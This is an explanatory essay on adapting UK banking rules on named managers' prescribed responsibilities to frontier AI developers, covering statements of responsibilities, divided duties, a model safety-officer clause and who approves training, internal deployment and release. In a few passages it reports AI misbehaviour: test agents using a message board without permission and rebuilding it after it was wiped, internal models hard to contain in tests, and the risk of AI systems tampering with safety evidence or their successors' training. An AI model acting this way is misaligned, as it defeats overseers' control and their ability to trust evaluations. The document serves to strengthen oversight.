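# Drafting prescribed responsibilities for named managers at frontier AI developers

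## What prescribed responsibilities are and where AI developers stand

A prescribed responsibility is a duty, worded by a regulator, that a firm must assign to a named senior manager. That manager, the holder of the responsibility, answers to the regulator for how the firm handles the matter, even when committees or deputies are involved. Prescribed responsibilities come from UK banking regulation, where they have been in force since 2016. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, do not have to assign them. Laws in California and New York, and a set of voluntary commitments to the White House, have begun to call for published safety policies, incident reports and outside auditors, but they do not specify which executive is responsible for what.

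### The problem in banking

The banking failures of 2008 cost the British public a great deal of money, and very few senior bankers suffered any penalty. In 2012 Parliament set up a Commission on Banking Standards, which came to blame what it called an "accountability firewall". A minister said in a later House of Lords debate that this had let senior individuals escape responsibility for serious failings in their firms (Parallel Parliament, *Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards Debate*, 2016). The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices conduct in UK finance, wrote in its response to the Commission that when things went wrong, individuals claimed ignorance or hid behind collective decisions, and there was often little realistic prospect of enforcement against them.

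An executive who did not know about a problem could reply that nobody had made it his job to know, and one who sat on the committee that approved a product could truthfully reply that the committee had decided. Naming one person in advance as responsible for a defined matter is meant to address both excuses by giving that person a duty to find out about problems and making them answerable for the committee's decision.

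The Commission's final report, in June 2013, proposed this as a Senior Persons Regime. According to UK Parliament's *Banking Commission publishes report on changing banking for good*, the aim was to attach the most important responsibilities within banks to specific people. The older Approved Persons Regime had vetted people before they took up important posts but left it vague what each was responsible for. The Bank of England's *BoE response to final report of Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards* took up the Commission's principle that "responsibility that is too thinly diffused can be too readily disowned". The Bank accepted that large organisations have to delegate tasks, but said that delegation must not dilute the responsibility of the people at the top.

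### The UK regime and its three documents

The result was the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in March 2016 and reached most other financial firms by the end of 2019. Regulators approve the most senior managers individually, firms certify each year a wider group of staff who could do serious harm, and basic conduct rules bind nearly everyone. Only the part covering senior managers matters for what follows.

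To hold a senior manager liable when something goes wrong, the regulator has to show that the firm broke a rule in an area for which that manager was responsible, and that the manager failed to take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. Lawyers call this the "reasonable steps" test. The exact wording of a responsibility matters because it determines which area the manager answers for. Senior managers who recklessly cause a bank to fail also commit a criminal offence, punishable by up to seven years in prison. The evidence on whether any of this has changed how bankers behave comes later.

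The regime has three instruments. The first is the list of prescribed responsibilities. The FCA's *SYSC 24 Senior managers and certification regime*, a chapter of its rulebook, listed 21 of them in mid-2026. They include responsibility for the firm's policies for countering financial crime, for the independence and performance of the risk function, and for acting as the "whistleblowers' champion". A firm must allocate each responsibility that applies to it and make clear who holds which. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, keeps its own list. In banks, insurers and the larger firms under the FCA, each activity, business area and management function must also have a senior manager with overall responsibility for it. The prescribed responsibilities are therefore better understood as the duties that regulators were unwilling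 to let firms divide up in their own way than as a full account of what managers do.

The second instrument is the statement of responsibilities, a single document for each senior manager that sets out what that person is responsible for managing. The third is the responsibilities map, which larger firms must keep. It shows who holds each responsibility across the firm, along with reporting lines and committees. A regulator can use the map to check whether the individual statements together leave anything out. Maintaining the map is itself a prescribed responsibility.

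A responsibility is divided when it is split into parts with different holders, and shared when two or more people each hold all of it. The FCA tolerates dividing a responsibility, mainly in larger and more complex firms, as long as every part is assigned and, in general, no more than two managers are involved. It discourages sharing because, as the history above shows, two people who each hold the whole of a duty can each blame the other. It gives a job share and a handover between a departing manager and a successor as cases where sharing is justified.

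Other countries have copied the idea but list the duties differently. Australia's Financial Accountability Regime, which has applied to banks since 2024 and to insurers and pension trustees since 2025, uses ministerial rules that list responsibilities and positions, and anyone who holds one of them is an "accountable person". Hong Kong's securities regulator has a much shorter list of eight core functions, including risk management, information technology and compliance, and each firm must put at least one "manager-in-charge" over each function. Ireland, whose regime started in July 2024, attaches "inherent" responsibilities to particular jobs and adds a list of prescribed ones that the firm must allocate. The Irish method needs job titles that mean roughly the same thing from one firm to the next, as they do at banks but mostly don't at AI companies.

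### The argument over AI inside banks

Three UK regulators, the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA, asked in their joint discussion paper *DP5/22* (October 2022) whether AI should have its own prescribed responsibility. The question concerned banks and insurers that use AI, not the companies that build it.

Under the regulators' existing rules, no senior management role was dedicated to AI. The chief operations function was responsible for technology systems and the chief risk function for risk controls. Some senior manager also had to have overall responsibility for each activity, including any use of AI within it. But the regulators cited a report in which the AI Public-Private Forum, a group convened by the Bank and the FCA, found firms unsure how to split responsibility for AI between managers. They also cited guidance from IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, that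 firms should have designated senior management over the development, testing, deployment and monitoring of AI. Their tentative view was that AI use had arguably not yet become material or pervasive enough to justify a new responsibility. They wrote that some weeks before the release of ChatGPT, and it is hard to imagine anyone relying on that argument now.

The paper also raised a weaker option, a certification role for AI modelled on an existing one for algorithmic trading. The existing role covers people who approve the deployment of a trading algorithm or changes to it, have significant responsibility for monitoring it, or decide whether it complies with the firm's obligations. It applies to less senior staff, but it specifies particular acts of approval, which a general responsibility "for AI" would not.

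A year later, the Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023) summarized the responses, which numbered 54 according to Freshfields' *A year on from the FCA’s Discussion Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Most respondents opposed a new prescribed responsibility. Several argued that a firm has too many potential uses of AI for one manager to answer for, that existing responsibilities already covered AI, or that they could if firms added it to existing managers' statements of responsibilities. Many wanted the local owners of each system to remain accountable for it. Some objected on principle to rules that single out a technology, and two feared that the responsibility would fall to an already overloaded chief operations officer.

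The minority thought a named holder would create an incentive for meaningful accountability over how firms deploy and oversee AI. Two respondents added that the regulator would benefit from having a single point of contact.

The majority opposed a new duty, but other answers in the same document show some doubt about what the existing duties require. Most respondents said that their governance structures were sufficient for AI or that firms were adapting them, yet several asked the regulators to clarify who within a firm is accountable for the outcome of an AI application. Most also wanted guidance on what "reasonable steps" would mean for AI, provided it was practical.

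The first objection is much weaker for a company that builds frontier models than for a bank. A bank uses AI as a tool across lending, fraud detection, trading and customer service, whereas a developer's models are its main product, and its most important decisions (whether to train, release or restrict a given model) are few enough to list. The claim that existing responsibilities already cover AI does not apply to developers, because they have no prescribed responsibilities that could cover it. The concerns about overload and local owners still apply, the latter because the person who understands a model's test results is rarely the most senior person at the company. Both are reasons to avoid a single responsibility "for AI" at a developer, but not to avoid several narrower ones.

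The regulators did not create the new responsibility, and they have kept to that position since. The House of Commons Treasury Committee opened an inquiry in February 2025 and published its report, *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), in January 2026. The Committee asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of the year, including on what senior managers must be able to show when AI causes harm, but no new rules followed. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) summarises the April 2026 replies, in which the Treasury said that existing rules already oblige firms to manage risks from AI, and the Bank of England rejected the Committee's charge that it was taking a "wait and see" approach. In June the trade publication FOW (2026) quoted an FCA blog post saying that the regulator was "not going to introduce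 new regulations for AI" and would rely on frameworks such as the senior managers regime.

The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), published in July, examined how AI might reshape the sector by 2030. One of its seven recommendations was to monitor the move to autonomous models and adapt regulatory frameworks to it. But the law firm A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) concluded that the senior managers regime would stay as it was, with some clarification to come on autonomous AI. The FCA published its promised guidance on 19 October 2026. Governance and accountability is one of its three main subjects, according to *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), a note by the law firm Latham & Watkins reposted by LawFuel. Rundle (2026), a practitioner, argued in *AI exposes senior management accountability gap*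 that the guidance does little to clarify what the regulator expects.

The UK is moving to loosen the regime, which matters for any proposal to apply it to AI companies. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) explains that a Financial Services and Markets Bill, which had reached committee stage in the House of Lords by July 2026, would remove the more prescriptive requirements from the statute.

### What binds AI developers now

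Financial regulators may soon gain some power over AI developers as suppliers. The Treasury Committee wanted the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers as "critical third parties", companies whose failure could disrupt the financial system, and the Treasury expected to make its first decisions in 2026. But that power concerns the resilience of services sold to banks and has little to do with whether a model is safe to release.

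The rules that do concern severe risks from models rest mostly on the safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits those risks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are examples. The company usually picks a few severe risks, such as help with making biological weapons, and sets a capability threshold for each, a level of capability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. It then runs capability assessments, which are tests and analysis of what a model can do, and promises to act if a model reaches a threshold. It may more closely guard the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run it. It may also restrict release, or even internal deployment, which is the use of the model inside the company that built it.

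At each step in that sequence, someone has to judge whether the tests were good enough, whether the model fell short of the threshold, or whether the safeguards will hold. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind and to assign roles and responsibilities for carrying them out. The promise was voluntary and did not specify the roles.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turned part of this into law. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties and must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The law contains little about responsibility inside the company. The framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries out its own procedures,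 which a developer could do by describing an executive's duties, a committee or a sign-off process.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, was amended to bring it close to the Californian text. It imposes similar duties and places an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator. The version the legislature first passed, in June 2025, went slightly further by requiring a developer's safety protocol to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a similar requirement. Under either clause, a company could have named one executive responsible for all compliance, without separate managers for release, testing or security.

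Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires AI developers to produce a statement of responsibilities or a responsibilities map, and no enacted law elsewhere appears to do so. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice is closer to such a requirement, because signatories agree to allocate responsibility for severe risks across the organisation.

The newest commitments, made in the United States, are also voluntary. "What's In A Name?", by the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026), describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Reuters (December 2026), in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor", reported the first deadlines: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside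 auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. A company can do both without saying which executive is responsible for either. The standards on internal controls are more likely to lead companies to name one, because an auditor who tests a control will ordinarily want to know who is responsible for it.

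## How a prescribed responsibility is worded

### An entry in the FCA's table

The FCA publishes its prescribed responsibilities in a three-column table that gives each duty in a line or two, with an explanation and a reference letter. Duty (d), on financial crime, covers the firm's policies and procedures for countering the risk that criminals will use the firm. The explanation adds the anti-money-laundering rules that apply to the firm. It also covers the overlap with the money laundering reporting officer, whom many firms have to handle suspicions raised by staff. A firm may give duty (d) to that officer, but if it gives the duty to someone else, the duty also includes supervising the officer, so that no task is left out of both jobs.

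Most of the careful drafting is in the explanations. In the FCA's version, in force since July 2026, an explanation may extend the duty, narrow it, define a word in it or limit it to certain firms. For example, one manager is responsible for the firm's compliance with the rules on responsibilities maps, but the explanation excludes the allocation of the responsibilities that the map records. Without that exclusion, the person who keeps the map might have to answer for someone else's choice of who holds each responsibility. Another explanation restricts "independence" to the independence that other rules already require, so the holder does not have to argue about what true independence would be.

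The letters that label the duties run out of order and include (b-1) and (za), but a firm and its supervisors can use them to refer to the same duty across many documents, even after its wording changes.

### What the verbs commit a holder to

The FCA does not define the verbs in its table, so the right-hand column below is a reading of their ordinary meaning in context.

| Wording | Where the FCA uses it | What the holder answers for |
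|---|---|---|
| Managing | The firm's internal stress tests | Running the activity and deciding how to do it |
| Ensuring the accuracy and timeliness of | Information for regulators about stress tests | A stated quality in the result |
| Leading the development of | Training policies for board members | Getting a policy written, and its content |
| Monitoring the effective implementation of | Training policies for other senior managers | Finding out whether the policy works, whoever wrote it |
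| Safeguarding the independence of | The risk, compliance and internal audit functions | Protecting a function from the people it checks |
| Oversight of the performance of | The same three functions | Judging whether the function does its job, without doing the job |
| Taking reasonable steps to ensure | Separation of outsourced internal auditors from external auditors | Adequate effort towards a result |

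The biggest difference in wording is between running something and overseeing it. The FCA expects firms normally to give the oversight duties for risk, compliance and audit to non-executive directors, who do not manage the business. The PRA's *Strengthening individual accountability in banking* (2026) illustrates the difference with two hypothetical cases. In one, a business unit repeatedly breaches its risk limits and then loses so much that the bank breaches its capital requirements. The PRA would look first at the executives, but if they had reported the breaches to the risk committee, the PRA might also ask whether the committee discussed them. In the other, the risk committee has never advised the board on how much risk to accept, and the PRA would look first at the committee's chair.

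In enforcement, the reasonable steps test applies whether a duty says "ensuring" or "taking reasonable steps to ensure", so "ensuring" is less strict than it sounds. The choice between "managing" and "overseeing" matters more. If an AI developer's head of testing only "oversees" capability assessments, that person can argue that running them properly was a subordinate's job.

### What goes into a manager's statement

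The regulator words the duty, and the firm then writes the statement of responsibilities that records who holds it. The drafting rules are in the FCA handbook section *SUP 10C.11 Statements of responsibilities*. Each manager has one statement for each firm. It should be complete in itself and not refer to other documents, so if the annual report contains something relevant, the statement should summarise it. It should also be succinct, clear, and consistent with colleagues' statements and the responsibilities map. Whatever the firm adds must not reduce, alter or dilute the prescribed duty. For example, a bank cannot write in the statement that a manager's financial crime duty covers only frauds above a certain sum.

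Because a self-contained statement is often hard to keep succinct, the PRA sets a compromise guideline of 300 words of free text for each responsibility, which it kept when it revised its guidance in April 2026. The PRA will not discourage longer text that is clear and useful, but it warns that text well below 300 words will probably lack necessary detail, except at smaller and simpler firms. When the FCA issued its own guidance in 2018, the trade publication Professional Adviser reported a figure of about 300 words, but the FCA's current handbook section sets no word limit. According to Simmons & Simmons, the Financial Services and Markets Bill would repeal the statutory requirements about these statements, among others. Regulators' rules and guidance would then govern more of the drafting.

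The PRA wants the free text to describe what a manager is responsible for, not how they do the job or what skills it requires. It objects to statements that read like generic job descriptions, and it expects firms to break a broad duty into its main tasks. In its example, a manager is responsible for maintaining a bank's recovery plan and its "resolution pack" (the information the authorities would need if the bank failed). That manager's statement should include presenting the recovery plan to the board for approval before the PRA receives it, and ensuring the PRA is told of any material change to the pack within a month. A supervisor can check whether the manager did each of these tasks.

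The ban on referring to other documents would matter even more at an AI developer. If a statement made someone "responsible for the duties in our safety framework", the company could change that manager's duties by rewriting the framework, without changing the statement. The FCA's table often refers to other rules, but a bank cannot edit those rules.

### Divided and shared duties

The FCA tolerates dividing a duty between two managers but discourages sharing one. In April 2026 it expanded its guidance on division, adding that dividing a duty may be appropriate where the parts follow the way senior managers already split the business. The FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026) warned firms that this flexibility may be short-lived, because a second phase of reform could change the duties themselves.

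If a firm divides a responsibility among several managers, each manager's statement must identify that person's part, name the other holders and explain the reason for the arrangement. If the firm doesn't clearly assign some part to anyone, the FCA assumes that all the holders are jointly responsible for it. Suppose a developer makes one manager responsible for testing models before release and another for testing them after release, but neither statement mentions models that are deployed only internally. Both managers would be responsible for testing those models. This default gives each manager a good reason to read the other's statement before signing their own.

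The PRA's rule is nearly the reverse. A bank may share a PRA duty but not split it, so each holder is fully accountable for all of it. The bank must record the duty in identical words in each holder's statement, and can then use the free text to explain how the arrangement works in practice. For instance, where the heads of finance and risk share responsibility for financial reporting, each one's statement should list the regulatory returns that person handles. The PRA softens the rule a little when enforcing it. In its example, two people jointly head a trading division and one concentrates on equities. Both are accountable for the whole division, but after a breach in equities the PRA may consider each co-head's focus when it judges whether that person took reasonable steps.

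The PRA's approach protects better against gaps, while the FCA's is fairer to specialists. At an AI developer, a manager held accountable for a whole duty would often be unable to oversee all of it. The head of security may be unable to judge a biology test, and the head of testing may know little about securing a data centre. A regulator could avoid most of this problem by writing two duties where the work needs two kinds of expertise, and reserving the division of a single duty for cases it did not foresee.

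### The rule that catches everything else

No regulator's list of prescribed responsibilities will cover every activity. The FCA's *SYSC 26 Senior managers and certification regime* covers the rest by requiring that a senior manager have "overall responsibility" for each activity. The FCA wants firms to allocate responsibility expressly and with thought, not by implication or default. It acknowledges that filling a legal gap is not the rule's main purpose, because anything unassigned would fall to the chief executive anyway.

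A manager with overall responsibility for a function has ultimate responsibility, under the board and the chief executive, for managing or supervising it. That manager also has the primary and direct job of briefing the board about the function and putting matters to the board for decision, but need not have the final say or run the function from day to day. In the FCA's example, a head of sales reports to an executive director, who reports to the board about sales, and the director has overall responsibility. Someone who only provides oversight does not have it. The regime allows exceptions, including for the legal department, which a firm may put under someone who is not a senior manager as the regime defines the term.

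An AI developer would probably need a rule covering every activity more than a bank does. Banks have done roughly the same things for decades, whereas a developer may start a new activity within a month. A team that gives a model free access to the company's own research systems may have no product manager and no customer. A regulator's list written a year earlier could easily omit that team's work, but the rule would still require the company to make someone responsible for it.

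### The FCA's map of itself

The FCA is not subject to its own regime, but it applies the principles to its senior staff and publishes the result, which is a useful example. The FCA's *Senior Managers Regime* (2024) names a holder for each prescribed duty that the FCA treats as applicable to itself and marks the rest "Not applicable". It also lists 65 overall responsibilities, down from 84 in the FCA's *Senior Managers Regime* (2023). Some of the cuts were needed because the 2023 list included the evaluation of the chair's performance twice.

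Duty D, on financial crime, is divided between two people. The chief operating officer holds part (a), the policies against financial crime, "excluding our obligations for suspicions of money laundering". An executive director of enforcement holds part (b), compliance with the obligation to report such suspicions under the Proceeds of Crime Act. Part (a) excludes all obligations about these suspicions, but part (b) covers only reporting them under one Act. Neither person is therefore responsible for any other obligation about them, although under the FCA's own default both would be. The gap is probably harmless, but it shows how easily one appears when a drafter words the exclusion and the matching duty differently.

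The wording of duty L, on the risk function, became less clear between the two editions. In 2023 the chair of the risk committee was responsible for safeguarding the function's independence and overseeing its performance. In the 2024 edition, the first half no longer makes clear whose independence the chair should safeguard, and the second half became "assuring FCA oversight of risk as it relates to the FCA oversight" of that performance. A reader can guess what the drafter meant, but a manager facing a penalty would have a good argument that the guess was not binding.

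The overall responsibilities vary widely in detail. One reads only "Human resources", while another, for regulatory transactions, lists four types of application. Several have two holders, and three executives hold "The Supervision model and framework" between them. The map does not give reasons for these arrangements or show whether the holders divide the work or share it, though the FCA asks firms to include both points in their managers' statements. The FCA's own individual statements may explain more. Even so, the FCA found its own rules hard to follow in a public document, so an AI company doing this for the first time should expect to need several drafts.

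### Precision against breadth

One objection to detailed duties is that they can leave gaps. Under an old legal maxim, mentioning one thing excludes others, so a manager whose duty lists five tasks will say that a sixth was not his responsibility. Detail can also turn the job into box-ticking, where the manager completes and documents the listed tasks without thinking further. Both objections are stronger in AI than in banking, because a list of dangerous capabilities or testing methods may be out of date within months.

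The usual objection to broad duties is that they are easier to escape. If the head of safety is "responsible for AI safety", the head of research can assume that a training decision was a safety matter, while the head of safety assumes it was a research matter. After an accident, each can plausibly argue that the other was responsible. A broad duty is also unfair to a conscientious manager, who cannot tell in advance what it covers.

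The PRA's guidance tells banks that a statement should be more than "a tick-box allocation of Prescribed Responsibilities" and that broad duties need breaking down. It also warns against text that is unduly complex or heavily caveated. This suggests that supervisors have seen both statements that are too general and statements that are too complicated. The guidance reflects a supervisor's judgement and does not compare how differently worded duties performed.

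Defining a duty's subject broadly and its contents precisely removes much of the conflict. The FCA's explanations often begin with "This responsibility includes", which gives examples without closing the list, so there is much less basis for applying the maxim. The rule against narrowing a prescribed duty prevents a firm from turning those examples into limits. The FCA also reads a firm's statements together to avoid gaps where it can, and the PRA may look beyond the documents to what a manager actually ran. Exclusions, by contrast, should be few and exact, and each should name whoever is responsible for the excluded matter.

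Box-ticking is harder to prevent through drafting. The reasonable steps test helps partly, because the steps that the PRA might credit include questioning management information critically and following up problems, and no checklist can show that a manager did either well. But a regulator applies that test only after something has gone wrong. Wording will not make managers look beyond the list before then, so a company that wants them to will have to rely on its culture and its board.

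### A template for AI duties

A clause for an AI developer can take its subject, included acts and exclusions from the FCA's table. Three more parts come from elsewhere in the UK rules.

The first addition is the holder's powers. The FCA expects a holder to have enough seniority, credibility, resources and authority to do the job. In banking this is a test of whom to appoint, and the FCA supplements it with a table of suitable and unsuitable holders. At an AI developer, where it is hard to tell from a title what its holder can stop, it is safer to write the power into the duty. The second addition is the information the holder must receive. Obtaining management information is one of the steps the PRA counts in a manager's favour, but a holder who depends on other teams' test results cannot obtain it unless those teams are required to hand them over. The third addition is escalation. This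 follows from the FCA's definition of overall responsibility, which includes briefing the board and bringing matters to it for decision.

These additions go beyond what a bank's statement would contain. The FCA wants only the required material in a statement, and the PRA prefers to leave details such as committee memberships and direct reports to the responsibilities map or to internal role profiles. A bank's statement can be this brief because a large rulebook already sets out what information its risk function can access and whom that function reports to. AI developers have no equivalent rulebook, so the regulator would do better to put powers, access to information and escalation in the prescribed duty itself, where the company could not weaken them.

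### From "responsible for AI safety" to a usable clause

Suppose a company's draft reads, "The Chief Safety Officer is responsible for AI safety." A regulator could replace that sentence with the following model clause, which is original and not the text of any law or company policy.

> The holder is responsible for maintaining the company's published safety framework and ensuring that the company carries it out. This responsibility includes (a) proposing changes to the framework to the board; (b) keeping a list of every model the framework covers, including models in internal deployment; (c) checking that teams have completed each step the framework calls for before the company relies on that step; and (d) recording every departure from the framework and the reason for it. It does not include carrying out capability assessments, deciding whether to release a model, protecting model weights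 or directing the response to an incident. The company must assign each of those matters to a named holder. Until it assigns a matter, that matter belongs to the holder of this responsibility. The holder may see any record and question any employee about the framework, and may pause a decision that depends on an unfinished step until the chief executive or the board has considered it. The company must promptly give the holder the results of every capability assessment, notice of every planned training run and release that the framework covers, and any staff report of a departure from the framework. The holder must report to the board every three months, and within two working days if the company departs from the framework or an executive overrides the holder.

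The clause is about 220 words long. It replaces "AI safety", which can mean anything from offensive chatbot replies to help with biological weapons, with the company's published promises about severe risks, which are better defined. This narrows the duty, since a danger not covered by the framework falls outside it except as a reason to propose a change. Under an overall responsibility rule, someone else would need to be responsible for offensive replies and other ordinary product faults.

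This wording replaces "responsible for" with "maintaining" and "ensuring", so the holder cannot claim to have only advised. The company can still rewrite the framework that the duty concerns, but the four listed acts stay the same whatever the framework contains, and changes to it go through the board. Act (b) is included because nobody will check an unlisted model.

The exclusions remove the four matters most likely to need other expertise. Their final sentence copies a mechanism from the FCA's financial crime entry, where the duty expands if the firm leaves the related job with someone else. Here, it gives the safety chief a strong reason to press for the other appointments.

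The power to pause is deliberately weaker than a veto, so that one executive can force a decision to a higher level but cannot block the company indefinitely. The time limits are placeholders, and a regulator might reasonably choose others. Having a limit is important because it lets someone later establish whether the holder met it.

If a research team began using a new model internally before anyone had finished testing it, the safety chief could say under the original sentence that internal research tools were a research matter. Under the clause, the model should have been on the list, the team should have finished the tests first, and the board should have been told within two working days. If none of that happened, the regulator could ask the holder about each failure separately, and the holder could answer by producing the list, the record of the check or the request for information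 that another team ignored.

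## Responsibility for release, deployment and training decisions

The model clause for a safety chief leaves out the decision to release an AI model, so another duty has to cover it. "Release" is too narrow a name for that duty, because a company makes choices about a model from the time it commits computing power to training until it switches the model off. Some of those choices can lead to severe harm before any customer has used the model.

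### Which decisions the duty has to catch

Eight kinds of decision can raise the risk from a model or leave a known risk in place.

| Decision | Why it needs its own entry | Can the company reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run | It is the last point at which the model does not exist | Yes, but it loses the computing power already spent |
| Internal deployment | Staff and automated agents start using a model that few outsiders have tested | Yes, except for whatever the model has already done |
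| Limited access for selected customers | It is the first outside use, sometimes with fewer safeguards | Yes, customer by customer |
| General release | Anyone, including an attacker, can probe the model | Yes, though customers will have come to depend on it |
| Publishing the weights | Anyone can run the model and strip out its safeguards | No |
| A material update | Earlier test results may no longer describe the model | Usually, by restoring the old version |
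| Loosening safeguards | The risk rises although the model stays the same | Yes, once someone notices |
| Withdrawal | Leaving a doubtful model in service is also a choice | Yes |

Several entries need clear boundaries, or teams will disagree about when each one applies. An update is material if it could change the result of a capability assessment or weaken a safeguard. This covers new tools as well as new training, because a model that can run programs poses different risks from one that can only write text. Limited access needs a cap on the number of customers, because otherwise a sales team could gradually turn it into general release by signing more contracts. For training runs, a regulator could use California's threshold of 10^26 operations, though it would also want to cover smaller runs that add a dangerous skill to an existing model.

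Decisions to restart training or evaluation belong on the list too. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) set out the choices that OpenAI's staff made before and during the summer's break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These included how to test an unreleased model of unknown capability, whether to supervise it, and how quickly to resume training and evaluation after a partial repair. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes one such restart, after OpenAI had wiped a message board that its test agents were using without permission. The agents built a new one within days. Resuming was probably among the most consequential decisions of the episode, although nobody had released anything.

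### Models that never leave the company

A duty limited to public release would miss the growing share of the danger that comes from models kept internal. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They say that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, that the models have been difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests, and that staff are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. The sources are anonymous and the report does not link the fears to particular test results, so it is better evidence of what employees believe than of what the models can do. But the proposal to keep models internal matters for drafting whatever the exact risk. Under a release-only duty, no manager would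 be responsible for a model too dangerous to release, and an executive could avoid the duty by keeping a model internal.

Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". One reason, given in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026), is that AI systems that a developer uses extensively could manipulate how it trains their successors and tamper with the evidence it uses to judge whether they are safe. A thief can also copy the weights of an internal model.

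Even so, the policy addresses many internal deployments only after they have happened. Anthropic commits to publishing an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models it has already analysed publicly. In its periodic risk reports, it also reviews internal deployments since the last report and discusses whether those decisions still seem reasonable. This is more than a company has to do, but a retrospective review cannot stop a deployment.

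Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now wants the law to apply earlier. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, reports that he proposed requiring a risk assessment whenever a company starts developing a model or tries to deploy one internally. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more powerful model could help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The holder of this duty is the natural choice to judge whether a model counts as significantly more powerful and when its waiting period begins.

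Researchers at a developer try out new versions of a model constantly, so no executive could approve each one. A duty can exempt routine experiments and apply only when the exposure to risk changes, such as when people outside the team that built the model start using it, or when the developer lets it act unsupervised on company systems or uses it to build or test a successor. Anthropic sets a similar threshold for its risk reports, which must cover at least the internal models it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

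### Who decides now

The three best-known safety frameworks all address who approves a model, but they do not all assign the decision to the same kind of person or body.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Internal experts, who draft the risk report | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff | The teams that prepare the safety case |
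| Who approves | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates | The "appropriate" governance function |
| Who else has power | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve in one situation | The board may reverse a decision | Not specified |
| What the text identifies | Two posts | One post | No individual post |

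At Anthropic, the experts' draft first goes through internal criticism. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or deploy. They send their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic (2026) describes as an independent body whose trustees hold no equity in the company. The board and the trust must approve the report themselves if "marginal risk" plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. A marginal risk argument holds that a model adds relatively little danger because other companies' models already create so much.

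This arrangement comes closer to a prescribed responsibility than anything in American law, but a regulator would want to close some gaps in it. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and each report covers many models, so approving a report is different from approving a release. The Responsible Scaling Officer must separately approve "relevant" development and deployment decisions. But the policy does not define "relevant" and makes the officer responsible for interpreting it, so the officer can decide when their own approval is needed. The policy also does not specify what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. In the terms used for banks, the two share the responsibility, which the FCA discourages.

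OpenAI's April 2025 text is clearer about who makes the final decision. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a designated person decides, which includes accepting any remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members, which limits its independence as a check. The board's Safety and Security Committee is a stronger check because, under terms that Delaware's attorney general announced in October 2025, it can halt a release even where the framework would permit one. Not For Private Gain argues that the nonprofit kept full control in only one narrow area after OpenAI's restructuring, safety and security, and must therefore answer for the Hugging Face incident.

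The roles in OpenAI's 2025 framework may have changed. In August, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a new version was coming. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, designated Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Under a part of the 2025 framework that OpenAI had not used before, a model at that level needs safeguards during development as well as before deployment, so deciding whether to continue training is itself a safety decision. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* grouped the company's safeguards by research, internal deployment and external deployment, roughly as a regulator would group the approvals.

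Google DeepMind's framework assigns release approval to governance bodies. When a model reaches one of its capability thresholds, the company may make it generally available only after a governance function has accepted the safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The September 2025 edition extended this review to large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly speed up AI research. An earlier edition named the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council as an example of the bodies involved. An outsider could not learn from either edition which person approved a particular model.

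### Anthropic's pause in November 2026

A decision to hold back raises the same questions as a decision to go ahead. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for the industry to slow down and disclosed three restraints at Anthropic. The company postponed its next frontier model's pre-training, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks to tighten security around the weights and improve the model's alignment with human intentions. It could extend the delay if dissatisfied with its progress by January. It paused the general release of new frontier models because the classifiers that screen for misuse fell short of the standard it thought more capable models needed. It also limited employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

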